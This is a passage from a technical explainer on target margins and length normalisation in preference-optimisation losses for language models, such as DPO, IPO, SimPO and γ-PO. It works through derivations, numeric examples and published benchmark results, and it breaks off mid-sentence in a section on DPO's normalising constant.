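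The researchers trained a PEGASUS model with 500 million parameters on four summarisation datasets and measured the gain in average ROUGE over the SFT model.

| Loss | Margin | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Constant | 4.27% |
| Margin | Proportional to quality difference | 3.63% |
| List rank (BRIO's) | Proportional to rank difference | 3.49% |
| Reward | None | 3.47% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity to the gold response. The results only partly support this, because BRIO's loss also uses only the order and did slightly worse than the loss that uses quality differences.

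The differences between the losses are also small. Choosing the starting checkpoint by perplexity instead of ROUGE raised the gain from 3.96% to 4.93%, which is more than the 0.80 points between the best and worst loss. On one of the four datasets, Reddit posts, the constant margin had the lowest ROUGE-1 (30.34, against 30.84 to 30.99 for the others). Any of these losses probably gives most of the benefit. The constant margin is still a reasonable default because it is simple and needs less memory than losses that process the whole list at once.

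### DPO's hidden margin

DPO has no explicit margin, but its formula contains one. The derivation starts from the objective of RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight β:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model. The policy that solves this problem reweights the reference model's probabilities by the exponentiated reward:

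$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference. Putting the trained policy in place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

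$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Regrouping the four log-probabilities by model instead of by response changes nothing in the value but shows the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where g = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) is the policy's gap and g_ref is the reference model's gap for the same pair. This is the logistic loss of the general template with α = 0 and m = g_ref. The reference model's own gap acts as the target margin, and it differs from pair to pair.

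Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. The reference gap is −10, so the target margin is −10 too. As the policy's gap grows, the loss with β = 0.1 changes as follows:

| Policy's gap | β × (gap − reference gap) | Loss | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | Rejected, by a factor of about 22,000 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | Rejected, by a factor of about 148 |
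| 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | Neither |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | Chosen, by a factor of about 148 |

At a gap of −5, the loss has fallen by almost a third, yet the policy still strongly prefers the rejected response. A pair with a reference gap of +10 also starts at a loss of 0.693, with the same gradient, although the policy already ranks its responses correctly. If the policy's gap then shrank to +5, the loss would rise to 0.974, even though the policy would still strongly prefer the chosen response.

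DPO thus rewards improvement over the reference model rather than a correct ranking. One argument for this is that length and rare words can lower a response's log-probability but have little to do with its quality. Subtracting the reference model's gap removes much of their effect.

### Why wrongly ranked pairs stay wrong

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied how often DPO corrects the order of a pair. It measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. DPO training logs usually show reward accuracy instead, which counts a pair as correct if the policy's gap exceeds the reference model's gap. The example pair therefore counts as correct at a gap of −5.

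Several well-known open models of the time, trained with DPO or RLHF, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four models with 7 billion parameters reached 53% to 54% with average log-probabilities per token, but only 40% to 42% with summed log-probabilities. The accuracies with sums are below chance partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their summed log-probability.

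Chen and colleagues then calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share p of raters prefers the chosen response, the gap at the optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective is

$$g^* = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the example pair, with g_ref = −10 and β = 0.1, a preference share of 75% gives an optimal gap of about +1, so perfect training would only just correct the order. A share of 70% gives about −1.5, and even a perfectly trained policy would favour the rejected response. Across the four models, real ranking accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points below the formula's median prediction over a range of β, so the objective allows a much better ranking than training reaches.

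Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Their theorem about this follows from the regrouped formula. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). In the example, c = 10 and the threshold is 0.313. With c = 50 the threshold is 0.007, so training that lowers the average loss to 0.5 is unlikely to correct that pair. The pairs hardest to correct had much longer responses, which is expected because c is a difference between sums over tokens.

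Whether this is a defect depends on whether higher ranking accuracy means a better model. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, Pythia's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed close to the reference model, but later in training accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. They also multiplied the reference gap in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, and the two measures moved together more closely when the factor was larger. A loss that forced every pair into the right order might therefore produce a worse model.

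All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the threshold comes from the formula, so it holds for models of any size. A better reference model reduces the problem because fewer pairs start with a large negative gap.

### Finite targets and offsets

The formula for the optimal gap also shows a weakness of DPO. If all raters agree, p is 1 and the optimal gap is infinite. Most datasets contain a single label per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as perfect agreement. Azar and colleagues proposed *Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO) in 2023 to address this problem. *SLIME* (2026), which introduces a later preference-tuning method, summarises their argument that deterministic preferences drive DPO's implicit reward towards infinity, so that the KL constraint no longer restrains the policy.

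Azar and colleagues traced this to the way DPO values a preference probability. DPO and RLHF both maximise the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. IPO maximises p itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss is a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g - g_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant τ plays a role similar to β. The loss is smallest when the policy's gap exceeds the reference gap by exactly 1/(2τ). Training on this loss widens the policy's gap when it is below that target and narrows it when it is above. A hinge loss would have no effect on a pair once its gap was large enough.

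A finite target stops the gap from growing without limit, but it doesn't ensure that the policy ranks the pair correctly. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 above the reference gap, so the example pair's target is −5. At that gap the IPO loss is zero, yet the rejected response is still 148 times as probable as the preferred one under the policy. Raising the gap further would increase the loss. The target is positive for this pair only if τ is below 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove an IPO counterpart to their DPO theorem.

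IPO has also done poorly in practice. *SimPO* reports results for IPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. In all four training settings, IPO's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 3 to 7 points lower than DPO's.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, or ODPO, adds a margin to DPO that reflects how much better the chosen response is:

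$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}}) - \Delta\big)$$

In the template, the offset Δ changes the target margin to g_ref + Δ/β. With β = 0.1, an offset of 1 adds 10 to the target margin. For the example pair, this raises it from −10 to 0, exactly cancelling the reference model's error. ODPO needs a source for the size of the difference, such as a reward model or annotator ratings, whereas DPO needs only the label.

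### SimPO's constant margin

Without a reference model, SimPO has no margin that varies by pair and uses one constant instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

This is the template's logistic loss with α = 1 and m = γ/β. The recommended settings are β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, so m lies between 0.2 and 0.75. The chosen response's typical token is about 1.2 times as probable as the rejected response's at a gap of 0.2, and about 2.1 times as probable at a gap of 0.75.

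A margin inside a logistic loss works differently from a margin inside a hinge. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\, \text{gap}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \text{gap})\big)$$

For a logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the gap has size β/2 when the gap equals the margin, and it never reaches zero. The table gives the size of this gradient for each loss as a percentage of its maximum, with β = 2 for the logistic losses.

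| Gap | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, m = 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Logistic, m = 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Hinge, m = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The margin moves the whole logistic curve to the right by 0.5. A pair that has just reached the target still gets half the maximum gradient, whereas under a hinge loss it would get none. Beyond the target the gradient declines gradually, and for a pair well past it, the gradient is about 2.7 times what it would be without a margin.

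*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which examines why preference training makes models confident in false statements, derives the same gradient for single tokens. The push on each token of the chosen response is β/|y⁺| times the sigmoid factor times (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. For a given sigmoid factor, a token at probability 0.5 gets half of the maximum push, and a token at 0.99 gets 1%. The paper argues that SimPO's margin keeps driving probabilities towards 1 after the chosen response already scores higher than the rejected one, whether or not its content is true. The gradient supports this, and the push continues even beyond γ/β, where the paper says it ends. But the pairwise losses in this family get information about truth only from the labels, so the margin can make the problem worse but is not its origin.

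SimPO compared the tuned margin with a margin of zero on two versions of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. It trained the Base version on an existing set of preference pairs. For the Instruct version, it sampled five responses per prompt from the model itself and paired the best with the worst.

| Model and margin | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
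| Base, tuned margin | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| Base, no margin | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Instruct, tuned margin | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| Instruct, no margin | 30.9% | 34.2% | 20.5% |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical problems on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The margin added about 5 points or more on the Base version and about 1 point or less on the Instruct version, possibly because the Instruct version had already been tuned extensively and pairs sampled from the model itself needed less extra separation. Even without a margin, SimPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in both versions. Removing the length normalisation lowered scores more than removing the margin did.

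In *SimPO*'s experiments, increasing the margin γ kept raising reward accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, so a larger margin is not always better. The average log-likelihood of the chosen responses also fell as γ grew. *SimPO* suggests a trade-off between separating the responses and keeping their probabilities well calibrated.

### Margins and mislabelled pairs

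A margin also increases the influence of wrong labels. If an annotator swaps the two responses by mistake, a hinge loss with a margin of zero pushes the worse response up only until it draws level with the better one. With a positive margin, the push continues until the worse response leads by the full margin. A logistic loss never stops pushing, with or without a margin, but adding a margin strengthens its push in the wrong direction on a swapped pair. In the table above, a margin of 0.5 raises the push at a gap of 0.5 from 27% to 50%.

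Noise also affects a loss when the same comparison has several labels. Suppose three of four labellers prefer one response. Without a margin, the logistic loss is smallest at a scaled gap (β times the gap) of 1.10, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 75% and so matches the labellers' split. With a margin of γ = 1, the minimum moves to 1.78, or 86%. A constant margin therefore makes the policy more certain than the labels justify, for both clear and doubtful comparisons.

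### Dynamic margins

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses noisy labels by giving each pair its own margin. Its method, γ-PO, requires a larger gap for pairs the policy already separates clearly and a smaller one for pairs it separates less clearly. It can be added to DPO or SimPO.

For each batch, the algorithm first calculates the policy's scaled gaps. It then chooses the margins that minimise the logistic loss plus a penalty, a KL divergence that keeps the margins close to equal across the batch. Without the penalty, every margin would shrink, because a smaller margin always means a smaller loss. Lowering a margin from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss by about 0.07 if the scaled gap is 0, but only by about 0.01 if it is 3. Together, the loss and the penalty therefore shift margin away from narrow gaps and towards wide ones. The policy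 then takes an ordinary training step with these margins.

Sun and colleagues show that γ-PO approximates label smoothing, which assumes that every label has a small probability of being wrong. Robust DPO, an earlier method, uses one such probability for all pairs, and it must be known in advance. In γ-PO, the implied probability is higher for pairs with narrow gaps. The approximation assumes that the change in margin is small compared with the gap, which is least plausible for ambiguous pairs, whose gap is close to zero.

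The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | With dynamic margin | Arena-Hard, SimPO | With dynamic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% | 55.4% | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 31.2% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
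| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

On three of the models, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose by less than 2 points. The standard errors on the raw win rates were about 1.4 to 1.5 points, so those gains could be chance. The Arena-Hard gains are more convincing. Training took about 0.5% longer than with plain SimPO.

The robustness test is weaker evidence than these results. Sun and colleagues swapped the labels in 10% or 20% of Mistral's training pairs and averaged the three benchmark scores.

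| Method | Original labels | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| SimPO with dynamic β | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| SimPO with dynamic margin | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

The dynamic margin had the best average at every noise level, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But its average also fell the most as the noise increased. Its lead over plain SimPO was 2.1 points on the original labels and 1.6 points with 20% of them swapped. If the method worked mainly by discounting wrong labels, its lead should have grown. These numbers fit better with a general improvement that has little to do with label noise.

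Another difficulty is that γ-PO sets each pair's margin according to the policy's own gap, which can be narrow or negative either because the label is wrong or because the policy is. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that policies start with many pairs in the wrong order and rarely correct them. Reducing the margin on such pairs weakens the training signal where the policy has most to learn.

### Uncertainty-normalised margins

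The more recent *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) instead bases the margin on how strongly annotators recorded preferring a response. The margin increases in equal steps from slight to strong preferences. The method also uses a *prompt scale* q, a learned number between 0.5 and 2, to account for noisier judgements on some prompts, such as vague ones.

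The scale q can enter the loss in two places. The *advantage-only* version divides the policy's scaled gap by q and then subtracts the margin. The *whole-residual* version subtracts the margin first and then divides by q. With a scaled gap of 1.5 (measured relative to the reference model, as in DPO), a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the advantage-only result is 1.5/2 − 1 = −0.25, so the pair falls short of its target. The whole-residual result is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, so the pair has met it. An uncertain prompt therefore needs a larger gap in the advantage-only version, whereas in the whole-residual version the required gap stays the same and the loss changes more gently around it.

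To learn q, the researchers divide the training prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They score every pair with the policy that was not trained on its prompt. They then train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt by minimising the whole-residual loss on these scores. The loss pushes q down for pairs that exceed their margin and up for pairs that fall short. They freeze the network before training the final policy.

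The learned scale may not measure annotators' uncertainty. A gap of 3 with a margin of 1 and a scale of 2 gives the same result as a gap of 2 with a margin of 1 and a scale of 1, so a single pair can't determine its prompt's scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that several pairs for one prompt can determine it under certain conditions, but most prompts in their data have only one pair. They also show that differences in response length can alter the fitted scale even if nothing else differs between prompts, so a third version divides each response's log-ratio to the reference model by the response's length in tokens.

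The researchers trained two Llama models on the HelpSteer3 dataset and had a separate reward model compare the models' answers with those of a DPO-trained policy on 800 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no difference from DPO. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with strength-based margin | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
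| γ-PO on DPO | 54.6% (51.3–57.9) | 49.8% (46.4–53.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Advantage-only | 56.9% (53.6–60.3) | 53.3% (49.9–56.7) |
| Whole-residual | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| Whole-residual, per token | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

By itself, a margin based on preference strength made no measurable difference for the smaller model and a modest one for the larger. The per-token version was clearly better. In a control experiment on the 8B model with q fixed at 1, it won 56.6% of comparisons with DPO, against 65.3% with the learned scale. Without length normalisation, the learned scale improved the strength-based margin by only about 1 point, so most of the gain came from combining the scale with length normalisation.

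On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same 8B policy had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the control, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. SimPO scored higher than DPO under the reward model but lower here, which shows how much such rankings can depend on the judge.

These results need confirmation. The main comparisons use a single random seed, so the intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Khorasani and colleagues did not exhaustively retune the competing methods. One of these, a version of DPO with a dynamic β, won only 8.7% of comparisons on the 8B model while writing answers more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that its settings were unsuitable. The new method also needs five auxiliary policies, and nobody has yet compared it with DPO using the same total compute.

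### One more setting to tune

Yuan and colleagues' complaint that the margin takes time to tune also applies to the newer methods. In SimPO, the target margin is m = γ/β, so tuning the scale β alone changes the margin too. For example, raising β from 2 to 2.5 with γ fixed at 1 makes the loss steeper and lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.4.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, point out that SimPO has no reference model, so it depends on β and γ to limit how far the policy drifts. They trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, and report that their own method was more stable across these values than DPO or SimPO. However, all three values are far below the range recommended for SimPO. With γ = 1, a β of 0.01 would mean a target margin of 100. The comparison is therefore better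 evidence of how badly a poor choice can turn out than of how SimPO behaves when tuned well.

Reward accuracy on validation pairs, the usual measure for choosing these settings, can also mislead. Najafi and Fyshe used it to select settings, and it favoured the smallest β for every model. In SimPO's experiments, reward accuracy kept improving with larger margins after the win rate had started to fall. Tuning the margin by accuracy alone may therefore lead to one that is too large, but checking the win rate requires generating and judging new responses for every value.

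Adaptive margins require tuning a different setting instead. In γ-PO, this is the weight of the penalty that keeps the margins similar. On Gemma, benchmark scores rose until this weight reached about 20 and then declined. Sun and colleagues list the extra setting among the method's limitations.

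## Dividing log-probability by length

The length exponent α sets the units of the score gap between two responses, so a target margin of 0.1 can be strict or negligible depending on α. With α = 0, the score is the summed log-probability, which penalises length. At an average of −1 per token, a ten-token response scores −10 and a forty-token response scores −40, so the longer response is e³⁰ times less probable even though both have the same average.

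### The three candidates at other values of α

Candidates A, B and C are ranked from best to worst. A has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −48, B has 10 tokens and −15, and C has 20 tokens and −18. The table shows their scores with four length exponents.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −48 | −15 | −18 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | −7.59 | −4.74 | −4.02 | C, B, A |
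| 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | C, A, B |
| 2 | −0.030 | −0.150 | −0.045 | A, C, B |

The policy is the same in every row. As α increases, A, the longest candidate, climbs from last to first, and B, the shortest, falls from first to last. No value of α gives the correct order A, B, C, because B outscores C only if α is below about 0.26 and A outscores B only if α is above about 0.84. Choosing α therefore can't replace training, but it determines which pairs training works on. The next table shows this for BRIO's hinge loss, with a target margin of 0.1 between neighbours and 0.2 between A and C.

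| α | Gap A, B | Gap A, C | Gap B, C | Violated pairs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −33 | −30 | 3 | A, B and A, C | 63.3 |
| 0.5 | −2.85 | −3.56 | −0.72 | All three | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | A, C and B, C | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.015 | −0.105 | A, C and B, C | 0.39 |

With α = 1, the loss pushes A and B up and C down. With α = 0, it pushes A up and both B and C down, so it treats the second-best candidate the same as the worst. This happens because B is half as long as C, so the pair B, C already meets its target.

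A margin of 0.1 hardly matters in the first row, where the gaps are around 30, because the better response reaches it by being 1.105 times as probable as the worse one. Losses on plain sums need larger margins, and Zhao and colleagues set the margin to 10 in the final SLiC runs, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. In the last row, 0.1 is too large. A leads C by only 0.015, so the pair still counts as violated. With a margin of 0.001, only the pair B, C would be violated.

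### From beam search to the training loss

Dividing by length comes from beam search, which has to choose among finished texts of different lengths. Comparing summed log-probabilities without this division favours texts that stop early. Liu and colleagues describe length normalisation as standard for comparing outputs in neural text generation, and trace it to 2014 work on machine translation. For BRIO, they kept the α that the original summarisation models used in beam search, and tuned the margin and the weight of the ranking loss.

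The table gives their settings. The last column converts the margin between neighbouring candidates into whole-sequence log-probability, assuming two summaries of average length and one token per word. Real token counts are somewhat higher, which would raise these values.

| Dataset | Average summary | α | Margin m | Margin in whole-sequence units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 23 words | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
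| CNN/DailyMail | 56 words | 2.0 | 0.001 | 3.1 |
| New York Times | 123 words | 2.0 | 0.001 | 15.2 |

The stated margin for the New York Times is a hundred times smaller than the one for XSum, but over twenty times larger when converted to a difference in log-probability between whole summaries. Margins from different papers can be meaningfully compared only after this kind of conversion.

The reason to use the same α in training and decoding is that beam search picks its output by the length-normalised score, so training should make that score reflect quality. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, argue similarly for α = 1 in chat models. They say that DPO trains on a log-ratio to a reference model, whereas generation roughly follows the average log-probability. This argument is weaker for chat models than for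 summarisers that use beam search. A chat model usually samples one token at a time and never compares the scores of whole responses, so there is no decoding score for the training score to match.

Even for a single summarisation model, the best α depends on what α is used for. When Liu and colleagues measured how well a model's scores agree with ROUGE, they searched for the α that gave the highest agreement on validation data instead of reusing the value from training.

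### What happens to the gradient

The score is a sum over tokens divided by |y|^α, so each token's log-probability enters it with the same weight:

$$\frac{\partial s(y)}{\partial \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

This weight scales the gradient each token receives from a violated pair. The weights sum to |y|^(1−α) over all tokens, which is a rough measure of the response's total influence on the update.

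| α | Per token, A | Per token, B | Per token, C | Total, A | Total, B | Total, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With plain sums, A has four times B's influence because it has four times as many tokens. With α = 1, A and B have equal influence, and each of B's tokens counts four times as much as one of A's. With α = 2, B has four times A's influence.

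According to Li and colleagues, an advantage of α = 1 is that long responses no longer dominate the gradient just because they have more tokens. The disadvantage is that each token receives a smaller push as the response gets longer. If a response is bad because of one wrong token, that token receives 1/10 of the push in a ten-token response but only 1/400 in a 400-token response. A plain sum gives the wrong token the full push in both cases, but it also gives the full push to every harmless token.

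The exponent α also changes the strength of the ranking loss relative to the likelihood term. BRIO gives the ranking loss 100 times the weight of the likelihood term on all three datasets. For an average XSum summary, one violated pair then pushes each token with a strength of about 15, compared with 1 for the likelihood term on each token of the gold summary. For an average CNN/DailyMail summary, where α = 2, the same pair pushes each token with a strength of only 0.03. The ranking loss therefore pushes each token more than 400 times harder on XSum, even though its weight is the same. Changing α requires retuning both the margin and the likelihood weight.

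### Summarisers that learn length from the ranking

SLiC's ranking loss sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, so Zhao and colleagues could test whether the trained model still needs a length correction when it generates text. They ran beam search with and without length normalisation on a 500-million-parameter PEGASUS model, before and after SLiC training. The table gives ROUGE-1 on four datasets, including SAMSum, which contains summaries of chat conversations.

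| Dataset | SFT, plain sum | SFT, normalised | SLiC, plain sum | SLiC, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 39.4 | 44.7 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| XSum | 47.0 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Reddit posts | 26.6 | 26.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| SAMSum | 50.3 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 54.6 |

Before SLiC training, removing length normalisation lowered average ROUGE by 5.15%. After training, normalisation made almost no difference: the SLiC model's average ROUGE was 3.42% above that of the normalised SFT model with it and 3.31% above without it. The researchers had tuned α for the SFT model, and a value tuned for SLiC might have helped slightly more.

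This is probably because training with the ranking loss corrects the bias toward short summaries. A summary that is too short and omits half the story ranks low among the candidates, so training reduces its log-probability until the plain sum no longer gives it an advantage.

This is evidence that sums can work, but it doesn't show that they are the better training score. Zhao and colleagues varied α only in decoding, and their version of BRIO's loss also used plain log-probabilities, so they never compared α = 0 with α = 1 in training. The summaries were also short, averaging about 20 words on three of the four datasets and 50 on CNN/DailyMail. Chat responses are often several times longer and vary more in length, so the ranking has a larger length effect to overcome.

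### Chat models trained without normalisation

*SimPO* did vary the training score, and its ablation on Mistral found the division by length more important than the margin.

Other evidence comes from losses that use summed log-probabilities without a reference model. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) applies a logistic loss to the difference between the two answers' summed log-probabilities and adds a likelihood term. SLiC does the same with a hinge loss. Li and colleagues list both alongside SimPO and give the average length, in characters, of the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2. They took the CPO and SLiC results from the *SimPO* paper but retrained SimPO themselves on the Mistral models.

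| Model | CPO | Length | SLiC | Length | SimPO | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.8% | 1,827 | 10.9% | 1,525 | 17.7% | 1,803 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.8% | 3,245 | 24.1% | 2,088 | 29.7% | 2,350 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 12.3% | 2,495 | 12.1% | 1,540 | 21.6% | 1,818 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.9% | 2,166 | 31.3% | 1,805 | 43.9% | 1,788 |

SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate on every model. CPO's answers are longer than SimPO's on all four models, by more than a third on two of them. The pairs A, B and A, C show how a score biased against long responses can produce a policy that writes more. With α = 0, A starts 33 below B, mostly because it has 30 more tokens. Raters often prefer the longer answer, so preference datasets tend to contain more pairs of this kind than of the opposite kind. The loss is large on such pairs until the policy has made long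 responses much more probable, which it can partly do by becoming less likely to stop. With α = 1, A already leads B, so the pair does not push the policy towards longer responses in this way.

Training on sums does not always make a policy verbose. SLiC also uses plain sums, yet its answers are shorter than SimPO's on three of the four models. One possible reason is that SLiC's hinge loss has no gradient once a pair reaches its margin, whereas CPO's logistic loss still does. Both methods that use sums have low win rates here, but it is uncertain how much of SimPO's lead is due to normalisation, because SimPO also differs from CPO in having a target margin and from both CPO and SLiC in having no likelihood term.

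### Dividing the log-ratio to a reference model

A length-normalised version of DPO divides by length too, but it divides a different quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

SimPO divides the policy's own log-probability by length, so the length exponent affects which response scores higher from the first step. In length-normalised DPO, the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio starts at zero and remains zero after division. Both responses in each pair therefore start with equal scores, and the division changes only how much later shifts in the log-ratios count in the loss.

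Suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both a 40-token chosen response and a 10-token rejected response. Ordinary DPO sums over tokens, so the chosen response gains 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The gap widens by 0.3 and the loss falls, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. After division by length, both gains are 0.01 and the loss stays the same. On datasets where chosen responses are longer, normalisation therefore prevents the loss from falling through a uniform rise in token log-probabilities.

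Dividing DPO's log-probabilities by length doesn't remove its hidden margin. Grouping the terms by model turns the formula into the template's logistic loss with α = 1 and a target margin equal to the reference model's per-token gap. For the pair A, C that gap is −0.3. With β = 5, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.313 once the policy's gap reaches −0.1, although the policy still gives C the higher average log-probability. Pairs that start in the wrong order can stay in that order, as under ordinary DPO.

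The scale β also needs a new value. With β = 5 on the per-token ratio, each token of a 50-token response has a weight of 0.1, the same as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. Each token of a 500-token response has a weight of 0.01. Length-normalised DPO therefore behaves like ordinary DPO with a separate β for each response, smaller for longer ones.

The Allen Institute for AI used this form of DPO for its open Tülu 3 models in 2024. Khorasani and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by length more directly in a control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the learned prompt scale, it raised their strength-based margin's win rate against ordinary DPO only from 54.8% to 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

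The normalised log-ratio also works in losses that consider each response separately. Let r̄(y) be β times the log-ratio divided by length. The logistic loss depends only on r̄(y⁺) − r̄(y⁻), so both values can fall together without changing the loss. The APO-zero loss instead decreases as σ(r̄(y⁺)) − σ(r̄(y⁻)) grows, and a trainer can use it alone or add it to the logistic loss with a small weight. At values of 0.5 and −0.5, the difference between the sigmoids is 0.245. If both values fall by 4, the gap between them is still 1, but the difference between the sigmoids drops to 0.018 and the APO-zero loss rises. This discourages a joint fall, though the gradient becomes weak once both values are far below zero.

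### A score that is not a probability

An average log-probability is the logarithm of a geometric mean of token probabilities, and these means don't add up to 1 over all responses. For example, a model that writes exactly ten tokens, choosing each with equal probability from a vocabulary of two, has 1,024 possible responses, each with probability 1/1,024. The geometric mean for each response is 0.5, so the means add up to 512.

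For a hinge loss this is harmless, because a hinge loss can rank any kind of score. For DPO it breaks a step of the derivation. DPO's unknown constant Z(x) cancels because it appears in the same form for both responses. If the reward is the log-ratio per token, the constant enters with the factor 1/|y|, and the difference between the two rewards contains

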